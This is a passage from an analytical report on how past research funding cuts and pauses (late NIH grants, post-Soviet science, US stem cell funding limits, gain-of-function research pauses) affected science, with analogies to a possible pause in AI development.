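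They also tested whether the affected fields were losing promise. Before the shocks, the affected researchers' funding and output followed the same trends as everyone else's. Afterward, the number of new companies and patents did not change in the wider industries and technologies concerned, where private firms do most of the work. Those numbers should have fallen if the fields had been running out of ideas. The increase in the affected researchers' own patents would also be unlikely in a declining field.

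The requirement that funding later recover excludes fields that governments abandoned for good, so the estimates describe temporary cuts and may not apply to permanent ones.

The fall in the total number of papers is also less certain than the other results. Researchers in the same program all lost money at the same time, so 1,300 people in 61 programs provide much less independent evidence than 1,300 separate cases would. When Babina and colleagues allowed for this, that fall was no longer statistically significant, but the falls in basic research, highly cited papers and papers in leading journals remained significant. They counted only papers in PubMed, so their results on papers provide little evidence about computer science.

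### When a cut reaches everyone

Like Jacob and Lefgren's study, both of these compare researchers who lost money with others who carried on as usual, so they probably understate the harm of a cut that reaches everyone. One laboratory head told Tham and colleagues that good people who leave "get picked up by other labs", which can happen only if other laboratories have money to hire them. The comparison can also overstate the harm to science as a whole. If Congress moved money from hip fracture research to Alzheimer's research, the comparison group may have gained what the affected group lost.

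Tham and colleagues think larger disruptions probably damage careers more than a late renewal does, and this seems likely. The federal cuts of 2025 reached many fields together. *Science under Threat?* (2026), a study of their effects on economists, reports that 53 universities announced hiring freezes, layoffs or smaller doctoral intakes between January and September of that year. In *Existential dread* (2026), physics students and faculty reported mostly negative effects, including worry about their jobs. It is too early to say how many careers the cuts ended.

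University researchers also differ from engineers at AI companies. The people in Babina and colleagues' data earned an average of about $70,000 a year, and many were students. Late grants most hurt people whose temporary jobs depended on the money. Engineers whose company kept paying them through a pause might be more like professors or the staff of a laboratory with several grants, whose employment barely changed. But late grants pushed people into worse jobs or out of the country, whereas an engineer impatient with a pause could leave for a rival that paid as well or better.

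## Soviet science after 1991

When the Soviet state ceased to exist in December 1991, scientists lost the funder of nearly all their laboratories. They had few chances to move to a laboratory that still had money, as American scientists who lost grants often could. This was the largest sudden withdrawal of research money in any of the seven cases. Most of the evidence on the collapse comes from histories and official statistics, but economists have also used the collapse for two strong causal studies. One follows scientists who received small foreign grants, and the other follows American mathematicians whose Soviet rivals suddenly arrived in the United States.

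*Russian Basic Science After Ten Years of Transition and Foreign Support* (Dezhina and Graham, 2002) gives the fullest account. Around 1990 the Soviet Union had about 1.67 million researchers. Some 1.15 million worked in industrial and defense institutes, 311,000 in universities and 210,000 in the academies of sciences, which did most of the basic research. Soviet science ranked among the world's best in theoretical physics and mathematics, but it was inefficient, partly because the state funded whole institutes without judging individual projects. About 97 percent of the money came from the state budget, so there were almost no other funders to replace it.

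### The money and the pay

The new Russian government regarded science as a luxury it could not afford. These figures from Dezhina and Graham cover government spending on civilian research and the number of people working in research and development:

| Year | Civilian science, share of GNP | Civilian science, share of federal budget | Research staff (1990 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 1.03% | 7.43% | 86.3 |
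| 1992 | 0.54% | 2.62% | 78.9 |
| 1994 | 0.46% | 1.96% | 56.9 |
| 1996 | 0.34% | 1.80% | 51.0 |
| 1998 | 0.28% | 1.58% | 44.0 |
| 1999 | 0.32% | 2.15% | 44.9 |

Federal spending on civilian science fell about fivefold over the decade, and spending from all sources fell about threefold. In *Science in the New Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology), Graham later estimated that Russia's science budget fell roughly tenfold. That estimate may be larger because it includes military research. The shrinking economy explains less than half of the fivefold fall. Science spending also fell by more than two-thirds as a share of national output, mostly in a single year.

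Institutes spent what they had on wages and almost stopped buying equipment. Even so, scientists' average pay ranked tenth among eleven branches of the economy. By 1996 the staff of Russia's second-largest nuclear research center had gone more than five months without pay, according to a memo from PONARS Eurasia, an academic network.

### Leaving science and leaving Russia

Russia had lost 55 percent of its research staff by 1999. Far more people left science and stayed in the country than emigrated, though emigration drew the most attention. The science ministry counted about 2,000 researchers a year emigrating permanently between 1991 and 1996. Other estimates, which include people on long contracts abroad, run from 7,000 to 40,000 for 1993 to 1996. Dezhina and Graham cite an estimate that ten scientists moved to other work inside Russia for every one who emigrated.

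A rough check supports that ratio. If Russia had a million of the Soviet Union's researchers, the 28-point fall in the staff index between 1992 and 1996 would mean a loss of about 280,000 people. Emigrants would then account for between one-fortieth and one-seventh of the loss. The ratio is only approximate because some of the others retired.

The official figures also miss people who had effectively left science. Many researchers stayed on an institute's staff list while earning their living elsewhere, and directors often encouraged this. About 70 percent of the scientists who emigrated around 1990, many of them well known abroad, continued in research, but only 20 to 40 percent of the larger wave of 1992 and 1993 did.

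The early losses of researchers were much smaller in the academies, where most basic research took place. By 1993 the Academy of Sciences had lost 6.5 percent of its 1991 research staff, while industrial institutes had lost 31 percent and universities 35 percent. The Academy's scientists still had posts, but their salaries had become almost worthless.

### A year's pay for $500

In December 1992 the American financier George Soros pledged $100 million to support former Soviet scientists. His foundation's first program gave $500 in cash to each applicant who had published at least three papers in leading journals since 1988 and declared that they would spend most of 1993 on research. To pay quickly, the foundation used these criteria instead of having experts judge each application, and the money arrived within four months.

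According to *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011), the sum of about $500 was roughly a year's salary for a scientist, and some scientists were earning as little as $7 a month. More than 28,000 people received it, at a total cost of about $14 million. The total was less than the yearly cost of the 100-person core team that the National Research Council proposed for the canceled Texas collider.

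Ganguli used regression discontinuity, as Jacob and Lefgren did for American medical grants, to compare scientists just above and just below the eligibility line. Comparing everyone who got a grant with everyone who didn't would prove little, because the rule favored scientists who already published more. For example, if two physicists each published two papers in 1992, one who had also published a paper in 1988 would have three in the qualifying period, while one whose earlier paper came out in 1987 would have only two. Nobody in 1987 could have known that the date would matter, so the two groups should be alike in everything except their eligibility.

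One complication is that many eligible scientists never applied, and errors in matching names made some ineligible ones look like recipients. Just above the line 26 percent received a grant, and just below it 11 percent did. The difference in papers between the two groups therefore reflects a grant for only about 15 people in every 100. Dividing by that share gives the effect per grant. For papers published from 1994 to 1997,

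(1.97 − 1.65) ÷ (0.26 − 0.11) ≈ 2.1.

Ganguli's full estimate, which also includes scientists further from the cutoff, is 1.9 extra papers. Those who had just missed the cutoff published 1.7, so the grant more than doubled output. The published version of the study (2017) reaches the same conclusion and finds that the effects lasted for years. Ganguli also tested a false cutoff of four papers. Everyone near it was eligible for the grant, so output should have been the same on both sides, and Ganguli found no difference.

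The grant also kept people in science, which Ganguli measured by whether they published at all. Half of the scientists who had just missed the cutoff published something between 1998 and 2002, and the grant raised that share by about 40 percentage points, though the estimate has a wide margin of error. The effect on staying was small and uncertain in the first four years, which is odd because a year's pay should have mattered most then. Ganguli suggests that the money may have kept scientists in touch with research until the economy improved.

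The grant's effect depended heavily on where scientists were based. Outside Moscow, it strongly increased their chance of staying in science. In Moscow, where there were better-paid jobs outside science and more foreign funders, it had no measurable effect on staying in science. It did seem to reduce emigration among Moscow scientists who kept publishing by 32 percentage points, but that number is hard to believe because only about 10 percent of publishing scientists near the grant cutoff moved abroad. Across all regions, the effect on emigration could be due to chance. In a survey Dezhina and Graham report, almost a quarter of grant holders in 1995 thought the foundation's programs prevented a brain drain, but by 1998 nearly all thought they could not.

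A second program gave $1,000 to each of about 2,000 leading scientists to divide among their teams. The leaders' publications rose by about 8 percent, but their emigration rate rose by about 6 percentage points. Ganguli suspects that staying productive made it easier for them to find posts abroad later.

The main results describe scientists who barely qualified for a grant, with three papers in about five years, while the country's best researchers had published many more. Even so, the effect was far larger than the one Jacob and Lefgren found for much bigger NIH grants. Ganguli concludes that a small grant does far more when a country has many trained scientists and almost no money for them. Modest pay during an AI pause might likewise keep people in the field, but AI engineers resemble the scientists in Moscow, who had other well-paid options.

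### When the mathematicians arrived in America

The emigrants who stayed in science created a second natural experiment, this time in the countries that received them. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, identified 1,051 Soviet mathematicians who moved abroad and still published after 1992, 336 of whom went to the United States. The newcomers to America had been far more productive than their peers, publishing an average of 18 papers each between 1978 and 1991, compared with 8 for the mathematicians who stayed behind and 7 for Americans.

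Soviet mathematicians had worked in near isolation for decades and had specialized differently from Americans. They published 1.4 papers for every American paper on integral equations, but only 0.06 for every American paper in statistics. Americans who studied integral equations therefore gained many new colleagues and competitors after 1990, while American statisticians gained few. Borjas and Doran used a form of difference-in-differences to compare the two groups before and after 1992.

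Some Americans expected to benefit. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had worked on one problem for twenty years before a Soviet visitor showed him relevant results that nobody he had asked in America knew. But on average, Americans whose work overlapped most with Soviet mathematics published less and received fewer citations. A mathematician whose choice of fields matched the Soviet pattern perfectly would have lost about 2.2 papers over 17 years compared with one whose choice was unrelated to it. Borjas and Doran describe this as a loss of about a third for the average American, but that is an overstatement because nobody's work overlapped perfectly. Among the ten most prolific Americans, the highest overlap score was 0.63, where 1 is a perfect match.

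The most exposed Americans also published about a fifth fewer highly cited papers. They were more likely to move to another university, usually a weaker one, and young mathematicians were much more likely to stop publishing. Americans who wrote papers with the newcomers avoided the fall in highly cited work, but only about 6 percent of the most exposed group wrote such papers, and they were probably unusual to begin with.

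Many others changed fields. Borjas and Doran (2015), in *Cognitive Mobility*, found that American mathematicians moved out of the fields where the Soviets were strong, and that new mathematicians avoided those fields for two decades. Younger and less productive mathematicians were the most likely to switch, and those who switched took longer to finish their next paper than those who stayed in a familiar field. If the benefit of the new Soviet ideas had outweighed the harm from the new competition, we would expect mathematicians to have moved into these fields.

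### Why moving talent need not raise output

The 2015 paper explains this with a simple model:

Y = I^φ × K^α × L^(1 − α)

Y is the amount of mathematics produced, I the stock of ideas, K the resources (such as university posts and computers) and L the number of mathematicians. The exponent φ measures how much mathematicians gain from one another's ideas, and α measures how much output depends on resources. If the number of mathematicians rises by m percent, the stock of ideas grows in step and resources stay fixed, the output added by one more mathematician changes by (φ − α) × m percent. With φ at 0.1, α at 0.4 and 10 percent more mathematicians, one more mathematician adds 3 percent less. If universities later create posts in proportion, only the benefit from new ideas remains.

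American universities did not create new jobs for the Soviet mathematicians who arrived. Federal funding for university mathematics fell slightly in the 1990s, adjusted for inflation. Harvard's president and the head of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations to help pay for Soviet arrivals, and all 54 refused. In the 1991–92 academic year, people from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union took 13 percent of new faculty jobs in mathematics, and 12 percent of new American mathematics PhDs were unemployed.

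*How High-Skill Immigration Affects Science* (Borjas and Doran, 2014) reports that the total output of American mathematics did not rise, because the newcomers' papers roughly replaced those that Americans no longer wrote. But before they emigrated, the newcomers had produced only about 3 percent as many papers as all American mathematicians, and a rise of that size would be hard to detect. Counts of papers and citations can also miss an improvement in the mathematics itself, because journal space and readers' attention are limited. Americans did begin to cite old Soviet papers about 40 percent more than the earlier trend would predict.

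The studies also don't measure world output, which depends partly on the people who stayed behind. Borjas and Doran found in *Which Peers Matter?* (2014) that when an extra 10 percent of the mathematicians in a field emigrated, those who remained in it published about 7 percent more, presumably because they had less competition. But the 5 percent of mathematicians with the best collaborators published 8 percent less for every 10 percent of their collaborators who left. Emigration therefore reduced the output of the mathematicians who stayed behind less than the loss of so many gifted people would suggest.

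Mathematics may not be typical. In a separate study, Ganguli found that Soviet emigrants in the life sciences and chemistry did more to spread ideas in the United States than physicists and mathematicians. But people in other fields also compete for fixed resources. An AI company that hired engineers from a paused rival would gain much less from them if it had no spare compute for their experiments.

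### Money was not the only thing that changed

The fall in research staff after 1991 is a poor estimate of the effect of a funding cut, because the borders opened, prices soared and the state collapsed in the same few years. Emigration would have risen even with full budgets, since the Soviet Union had long restricted scientists from leaving. The first prominent scientists left in the late 1980s, before the worst cuts. In a survey in 2000, more than half of researchers cited low pay as a reason to emigrate, and about 30 percent cited each of several other reasons, including poor equipment and political instability.

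The end of price controls raised the cost of heating and power. Inflation made a ruble budget worth less each month and wiped out savings that might have supported a family through a bad year. The Soros grants were in dollars, so they kept their value while salaries didn't.

The largest complication is the end of the Soviet state. About three-quarters of Soviet research was related to defense, and the new government chose to cut weapons work, so much of the fall in staff was deliberate. Soviet science was also unproductive for its size, so losing half the staff did not necessarily mean losing half the discoveries.

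Ganguli's study avoids most of these difficulties because scientists on both sides of the eligibility cutoff lived through the same inflation, open borders and political change. But it measures the effect of restoring a little funding, which may differ from the effect of losing so much, and nobody has a comparable estimate for the collapse itself.

### A partial recovery

Foreign funders kept part of the system going, and in 1999 they paid for almost 17 percent of Russian research and development, a larger share than in any other country. That year the government gave science all the money it had budgeted, for the first time since the Soviet Union ended, and the number of researchers rose by 0.8 percent. Students remained interested in science. Between 1992 and 1999, the number of graduate students grew 1.4-fold in physics and mathematics and 1.8-fold in biology.

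In 2003 Russian science was still less than half its Soviet size. The shortage was worst among mid-career researchers. The share of researchers who were in their thirties fell from 24 percent in 1994 to 18 percent in 1998 because so many had emigrated or found other work. New money could pay for more students, but it could not quickly replace their supervisors. Equipment remained old, and in 2001 the average researcher earned $60 to $90 a month.

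The old way of distributing money also survived. The Russian Academy of Sciences kept its institutes and most of its block funding, while the new foundations that awarded grants by competition controlled only about 7 percent of government spending on civilian research. *Russian Science Odyssey*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a later effort to change this, in which the Russian education ministry and American foundations both contributed money to build up university research.

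## The limits on embryonic stem cell funding, 2001 to 2009

In August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could support human embryonic stem cell research only on cell lines that already existed. The rule lasted until March 2009. States, companies and charities could still fund work on newer cell lines, and the field's scientists kept their jobs, as most AI researchers would in a pause. Most of the evidence comes from studies that count scientific papers, and these studies disagree about how much harm the rule did.

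### What the rule allowed

Embryonic stem cells come from an embryo about five days old and can turn into any of the body's more than 200 types of cell. Scientists hoped to use them to study disease and replace damaged tissue. A cell line is a stock of these cells, grown from one embryo, that keeps dividing in the laboratory. James Thomson's group at the University of Wisconsin made the first human lines in 1998 from embryos donated by fertility patients. Removing the cells destroys the embryo, which many opponents of abortion consider immoral.

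Since 1996 Congress has forbidden federal spending on research that destroys embryos, so a company, Geron, paid for Thomson's work. The Clinton administration decided that the ban did not cover research on the cells themselves. In August 2000 the NIH offered to fund research on any line made without federal money from an embryo left over at a fertility clinic, but the Bush administration halted the plan before the NIH awarded any grants.

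Bush kept the distinction between making stem cell lines and using them, and added a cutoff date. His *Address to the Nation on Stem Cell Research* (2001) put the number of existing lines at more than 60 and allowed federal funding for research on them because "the life and death decision has already been made". The NIH's *Notice of Criteria for Federal Funding of Research* (2001) required that the embryo had been left over from fertility treatment and that the donors had consented and received no payment.

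The NIH first listed 78 eligible lines, but only 21 proved usable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stem Cell Research*. Scientists who also worked on newer lines with nonfederal money had to keep that work entirely separate, which often meant building a second laboratory. Congress twice passed bills to loosen the rule, and Bush vetoed both, according to the report's 2009 edition.

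Federal spending on this research rose under Bush, from nothing to about $24 million in 2005. The loss was relative to what scientists had expected under Clinton's guidelines, so a before-and-after comparison of budgets would not show it.

### Counting the research that followed

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, made the most careful attempt to measure the loss. They reasoned that scientists who build on a discovery have to cite it, so they took 16 core papers on human embryonic stem cells from a list the NIH published in June 2001 and counted the papers that cited them each year until 2007, in the United States and elsewhere.

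For comparison, they did the same with 51 core papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing chosen genes. American scientists had also pioneered it in 1998, and it caused similar excitement, but no policy restricted it. Few laboratories worked on both subjects, so scientists could not easily switch between them. The comparison also accounts for the spread of science to other countries, which was reducing the American share of many fields.

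Their raw counts for the leading countries give a rough first estimate. Up to 2001, Americans published 442 papers that built on the stem cell research, and the other leading countries together published 444. From 2002 to 2007, Americans published 73 for every 100 from the other countries. The American figure also fell in RNA interference, from 142 to 120 for every 100. If stem cell research had followed that trend, its figure would have fallen to 84, and the actual figure was about 13 percent below that.

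The full estimate is much larger. It follows each core paper separately, allows for the paper's age, and counts 2001 as the first year of the shock. Furman and colleagues conclude that American output was 35 to 40 percent below the expected level after the policy, with the loss concentrated in the early years:

| Year | American follow-on research, compared with the expected level |
|---|---|
| 1999 | 36% lower (weak evidence) |
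| 2000 | 11% lower (could be zero) |
| 2001 | 51% lower |
| 2002 | 58% lower |
| 2003 | 60% lower |
| 2004 | 33% lower |
| 2005 | 26% lower |
| 2006 | 34% lower |
| 2007 | 21% lower (could be zero) |

The 2001 figure seems too early to be an effect of the policy, since Bush announced it in August and research takes roughly six months to a year to reach print. Furman and colleagues attribute the figure to the uncertainty that followed the presidential election, but scientists had begun much of the work published in 2001 before the election, when federal policy was becoming more generous. The low figure for 1999 is also hard to attribute to the policy, though it may be chance. Part of the gap probably had a cause other than the policy.

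The estimated loss also depends on the comparison group. Against papers that appeared next to the core papers in the same journals, the American shortfall was 46 percent in 2002 and 2003 and 22 percent from 2004 to 2007. Against research on adult and animal stem cells, it was 36 percent in the first period, and there was no shortfall in the second. Furman and colleagues distrust this last comparison because scientists who could not get money for embryonic cells may have moved to other stem cells. But such moves would have made the loss look larger, and it was smaller in this comparison. Either the policy discouraged American stem cell research of every kind, or the comparison with RNA interference research overstates the loss.

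### Who recovered

The recovery began in 2004, five years before the rule ended, and the richest universities led it. Output at the top 25 American research universities averaged 33 percent below the expected level, compared with 46 percent below at other American institutions. The top universities fell behind in 2002 and 2003 and then recovered almost completely, while the others recovered only partly.

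Rich universities could raise private money and build the separate laboratories the rule required. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004, and by 2006 donors had given it about $50 million, equal to two years of federal spending on the whole field at the 2005 rate. Furman and colleagues think private funding roughly matched federal funding in these years. Private money also replaced part of the lost grants in the shrinking federal programs, but few fields are as small or as attractive to donors as embryonic stem cell research was.

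Other scientists found partners abroad. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but not afterward, while the number with only American authors fell much more. Some scientists may have moved abroad. In 2004, more than 200 members of the House of Representatives wrote to Bush that researchers were leaving for Britain and other countries, but none of the studies of the policy counted how many left.

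### A study that found no lasting effect

In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (2015), Vakili, McGahan and colleagues concluded that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research. They searched a large database and found 1,847 papers about human embryonic stem cells published up to 2010. Americans contributed to 34 percent of them. The American share was also 34 percent in RNA interference, and it was 31 percent in other stem cell research since 1980.

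The studies count different papers and cover different periods. Furman and colleagues counted every paper that cited one of 16 core papers, even if it was on another subject, while Vakili and colleagues counted papers on the subject itself, whatever they cited. Only 42 of the 1,847 papers appeared in the first five years after Thomson's discovery, so the total reflects almost nothing of what happened from 2001 to 2003, when Furman and colleagues found the worst losses. If Americans had written none of those 42 papers, their share of the total would have been at most two percentage points lower.

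Vakili and colleagues also compared the American share of stem cell research with the American share of other fields, not how each share changed after 2001. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that the two shares would otherwise have been about the same. The American share of stem cell research might have been larger, since Thomson's laboratory had a head start.

Differences in period don't fully explain the disagreement between the studies. Löser, Kobold and colleagues (2012) examined papers by hand for *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* and kept only those that reported experiments with the cells. By their count, Americans led 14 of the world's 31 papers in 2003, or 45 percent. Furman and colleagues estimated that American output that year was 60 percent below the expected level. Fourteen papers are too few to settle the question, but the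 two methods clearly picked up different kinds of research.

Löser and colleagues also object to the comparison with RNA interference because any competent molecular biologist could take up that technique, whereas embryonic stem cells are scarce and hard to keep alive. This is fair, but it is unclear whether the difference makes the American loss look too large or too small. In their data, the American share was 41 percent from 2002 to 2006 and 42 percent from 2007 to 2011, but these figures start after the policy began, so they can't show an initial fall.

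All three studies are compatible with a delay of a few years followed by a recovery. Vakili and colleagues describe an early lag, and Löser and colleagues accept that the policy may have caused one. The field was tiny at the time, so the delay barely affects the decade's paper totals. Paper counts can't show whether the delay affected later discoveries.

Vakili and colleagues' figures for other countries are more striking. Ten countries, including Germany, France and Italy, restricted the research itself, often by law, and 34 allowed it:

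| Share of the world's papers | Embryonic stem cells, 1999–2010 | Other stem cells, 1999–2010 | RNA interference, 1998–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries that allowed the research | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Countries that restricted it | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The restrictive countries published less than half as much on embryonic stem cells as their output in other research would suggest. Some of that gap may reflect public attitudes that would have discouraged the research anyway, and the classification is debatable, since Japan is restrictive in this study but permissive in another. Still, restricting the research itself seems to have reduced it far more than restricting one funder's money. A binding AI pause would be more like a restriction on the research itself, because frontier AI companies use mostly their own money and losing federal grants would hardly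 affect them.

### The making of new lines

Bush's rule most directly affected derivation, the making of new cell lines. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields*, sorted 993 papers from 1998 to 2008 by topic and found that fewer than a tenth concerned derivation. Over the whole period, the United States accounted for 24 percent of derivation research, about six percentage points below its share of all embryonic stem cell research. Vakili and colleagues call this a 6 percent reduction, but it is a gap between two shares, not a fall over time.

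The American share of research on deriving new stem cell lines fell from 25 percent in 1998–2001 to 14 percent in 2002–2005, then recovered to 27 percent in 2006–2008. Over the same periods, the American share of work on turning stem cells into specialized cells, which scientists could do with the old lines, rose from 25 to 32 and then 33 percent.

The numbers are very small. Moon and Cho credit a paper to every country with an author on it, and derivation had 36 such credits for 2002 to 2005, five of them American. If the American share of derivation had matched the American share of the whole field, the United States would have had about 11, so the shortfall was roughly six papers. The topics are also loosely defined, because they come from search terms such as "clone cells".

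China and Britain each gained about 17 percentage points in derivation in those years, and South Korea gained eight. Four of the five American derivation papers from those years had foreign co-authors. Over the whole period 70 percent did, compared with 37 percent of American papers on specialized cells. These co-authors tended to work in countries with looser rules. Vakili and colleagues quote another study's interviewees in China, India and Brazil, who saw American reluctance as an opportunity for their countries.

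Some of the reported foreign progress was false. In 2004 and 2005, scientists in Seoul announced that they had made stem cells from cloned human embryos, which made American scientists fear they were falling behind. In January 2006, the Seoul scientists' university found that they had fabricated the results.

### State money

Several states funded the research themselves, partly to keep scientists and companies from leaving. California's program was the largest. In November 2004 its voters approved Proposition 71, which authorized $3 billion in bonds for stem cell research. By 2007 the states together were providing $250 million for embryonic stem cell research, according to Vakili and colleagues. The NIH spent $88 million on such research in fiscal 2008.

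But state money arrived slowly. New Jersey made the first state grants in December 2005, and by 2007 scientists had still received only a small part of what the states had approved. The American recovery had begun in 2004, so state money can't have started it. Private donors and foreign partners are more likely causes.

State funding changed where the research was done. Vakili and colleagues compared states that began funding in 2005 or 2006, including California and Massachusetts, with two that began later and with those that never did. Publication counts followed similar trends in all three groups until about 2007. They then rose quickly in the early states and declined in the states without programs, while the late states fell behind and recovered once their funding arrived. California ended up with 30 percent of the publications and Massachusetts with 12 percent. States that were already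 strong in biology were more likely to fund the research, but the similar trends before 2007 suggest that the funding itself made a difference.

This substitution left the research without the ethics rules that would have come with federal money, so the National Academies, a body of senior scientists, wrote voluntary guidelines in 2005. Critics also worried that the states would pay for the same research twice.

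The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13505* ended the limits in March 2009, although the ban on using federal money to destroy embryos remained. NIH spending on human embryonic stem cells rose to $166 million in 2010, including money from the economic stimulus, and by January 2013 scientists with federal grants could use 200 lines. Yet the American share of papers in 2011 was 41 percent, about the same as under Bush. Federal money may have needed longer to show results, or other funders may already have filled most of the gap.

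### A substitute for embryos

In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's group at Kyoto University turned ordinary mouse skin cells into cells that behaved like embryonic stem cells by adding four genes. In November 2007 Yamanaka's group and another at the University of Wisconsin did the same with human skin cells. The technique destroys no embryos, and some opponents of embryo research declared the debate over. Scientists were more cautious. They did not yet know whether the new cells were equivalent to embryonic stem cells, and the viruses that carried the genes could cause cancer.

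The restrictions gave scientists a reason to look for an alternative, but they probably deserve little credit for this discovery. Bush's order supporting methods that spared embryos came in June 2007, after the mouse experiment had succeeded. Yamanaka's group worked in Japan, where American funding rules did not apply, and found its genes by studying early mouse embryos, research that those rules had never restricted.

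Research on reprogrammed cells also relied on embryonic stem cells. Löser and colleagues found 512 papers on reprogrammed human cells up to 2011, and 392 of them also used embryonic stem cells, often just to check that the reprogrammed cells were like them. Löser and colleagues suggest that the new field grew quickly partly because many scientists already knew how to handle embryonic cells. A complete ban might therefore have slowed the search for a substitute.

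Nobody has measured how much the restrictions encouraged reprogramming, and one discovery is not enough to show a pattern. A ceiling on training compute would likewise give AI researchers a reason to find methods that achieve more with less compute.

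## The pauses on risky virus research

The pauses on certain virus experiments came from a fear that the work itself could cause a disaster, which is also the main reason people give for pausing AI. The limits on stem cell funding came instead from a moral objection to destroying embryos. Scientists stopped some virus experiments voluntarily in 2012, and the US government stopped funding a wider set in 2014 and again in 2025. Policy documents record this sequence well, but there is very little evidence on how the pauses affected research, because few projects stopped and nobody seems to have compared them with similar projects that continued.

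### A 60-day moratorium that lasted a year

In late 2011 two journals were considering papers about H5N1 bird flu by Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin and Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Their teams had produced strains that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu spreads among people. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government on research that others could misuse, first asked the journals to leave out some details. In March 2012 it supported publishing revised papers in full, unanimously for one and by 12 votes to 6 for the other.

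During this dispute, in January 2012, Kawaoka, Fouchier and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day halt to experiments that could make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. They extended it by almost eight months, after which three leading bird flu researchers called for the work to resume (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). The full group ended the moratorium in January 2013.

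The main product of that year was a draft rule, which the NIH presented to flu researchers at a workshop in December 2012 and issued in February 2013. Under it, officials above the funding agency would have to confirm that an experiment of this kind met seven conditions before the government funded it. One was that the virus could also arise in nature. Epstein considers this the most important, because studying a virus that would never otherwise exist creates a danger without helping to prevent one.

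The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson of the Pasteur Institute objected that the flu researchers had ended the moratorium themselves, without getting the views of funders, governments or international organizations. Shinomiya, Minari and colleagues (2022), in *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, call the decision to end it hasty. In December 2013, 56 scientists were still asking the European Commission to start analysing the risks and benefits.

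### The funding pause of 2014

Accidents at American government laboratories reopened the argument in 2014. About 75 employees of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have been exposed to live anthrax, and forgotten vials of smallpox turned up on the NIH campus. Neither incident involved the disputed experiments, but both made assurances about safety harder to believe. A group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic viruses until someone had measured the risks. A rival group, Scientists for Science, which included Kawaoka and Fouchier, said that the work was safe and essential, and that its benefits were too unpredictable to weigh accurately in advance.

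On October 17, 2014, the White House stopped federal funding for projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. This work is often called "gain-of-function" research, a loose term that can also cover harmless experiments. Agency heads could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security.

The pause affected well under 2 percent of projects at the main funder, one of the NIH's institutes. *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* (Shea, 2014) reports that the institute wrote to at least 14 institutions about 18 grants or contracts. The institute made 1,008 grants in fiscal 2013 alone.

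The government hoped to replace the pause with a new policy in less than a year, but took more than three:

| Date | Step | Months after the pause began |
|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | First public symposium at the National Academies | 2 |
| March 2016 | Second symposium | 17 |
| April 2016 | Risk-benefit analysis by Gryphon Scientific, a contractor | 18 |
| May 2016 | Advisory board's recommendations | 19 |
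| January 2017 | White House guidance to government departments | 27 |
| December 2017 | Health department adopts a review framework and ends its pause | 38 |

Half of the pause came after the experts had finished their review. The same researchers had already stopped this research for a year in 2012. Counting both pauses, a federally funded laboratory without an exemption could do it in only about 21 of the 72 months from January 2012 to December 2017.

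Two of the frozen projects went through the new review in 2018, and the health department approved both after changes meant to reduce the risks and increase the benefits. The others had presumably gone ahead under exemptions, changed their plans or ended.

### The rule that resulted

The 2013 rule and the pause both applied to named viruses. The advisory board improved on the rule by defining risky research as work likely to produce a pathogen that would probably spread widely among people and make many of them seriously ill. The 2017 framework used this definition, so it covered any pathogen. It also required that the potential benefits justify the risks, and that no safer method could answer the same question.

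The government did not follow all of the board's advice. The board had said that any study producing such a pathogen needed review, even if its purpose was to develop a vaccine, but the White House guidance exempted vaccine development and disease surveillance. The government did not remove those exemptions until 2024.

Over the next seven years, only four proposals went through the review, which Epstein says surprised its designers. The department approved two in 2018, funded only the less risky parts of a third, and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety staff, 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did research that might produce such pathogens. Some probably misunderstood the definition, and several may have worked at the same institution. Unless that explains the gap, the review was missing most of the work it was meant to catch.

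The line between covered and uncovered work caused a bitter dispute after COVID-19 appeared. During the pause, the NIH funded a project on bat coronaviruses, partly carried out at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The agency decided that the pause did not apply, but required the work to stop if a modified virus grew much better than the original. In 2021 Senator Rand Paul and Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH's infectious disease institute, argued over whether this was gain-of-function research. Epstein thinks they were using different definitions. The NIH has said that the project's viruses were too different from the COVID-19 virus to have produced it, and the origin of the pandemic is still unknown.

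Shinomiya and colleagues complain that nobody has adequately checked what this research has done for society. Three years of deliberation produced a procedure for weighing its benefits against its risks, but scientists still disagreed about how large either was.

### The order of 2025

The government issued a broader policy in May 2024. Epstein thought it was clearer than the old one but was puzzled that it dropped the requirement that a pathogen be a credible source of a future pandemic. In May 2025, when the policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federally funded research that might be dangerous gain-of-function work, and to write stricter rules.

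According to the Chinese news report *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (虎嗅网, 2026), the new suspension stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. Critics quoted in the report object that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and that some of the suspended antibody studies had no direct connection to a pathogen.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) set the replacement rules in July 2026, banning federal funding for one class of research instead of pausing it. The ban covers work that could seriously harm society and is likely to have any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or recreating an extinct one. A single review body will examine borderline projects. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life science funding for up to five years. The policy does not cover privately funded research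 at institutions that take no federal money, and it generally allows purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents.

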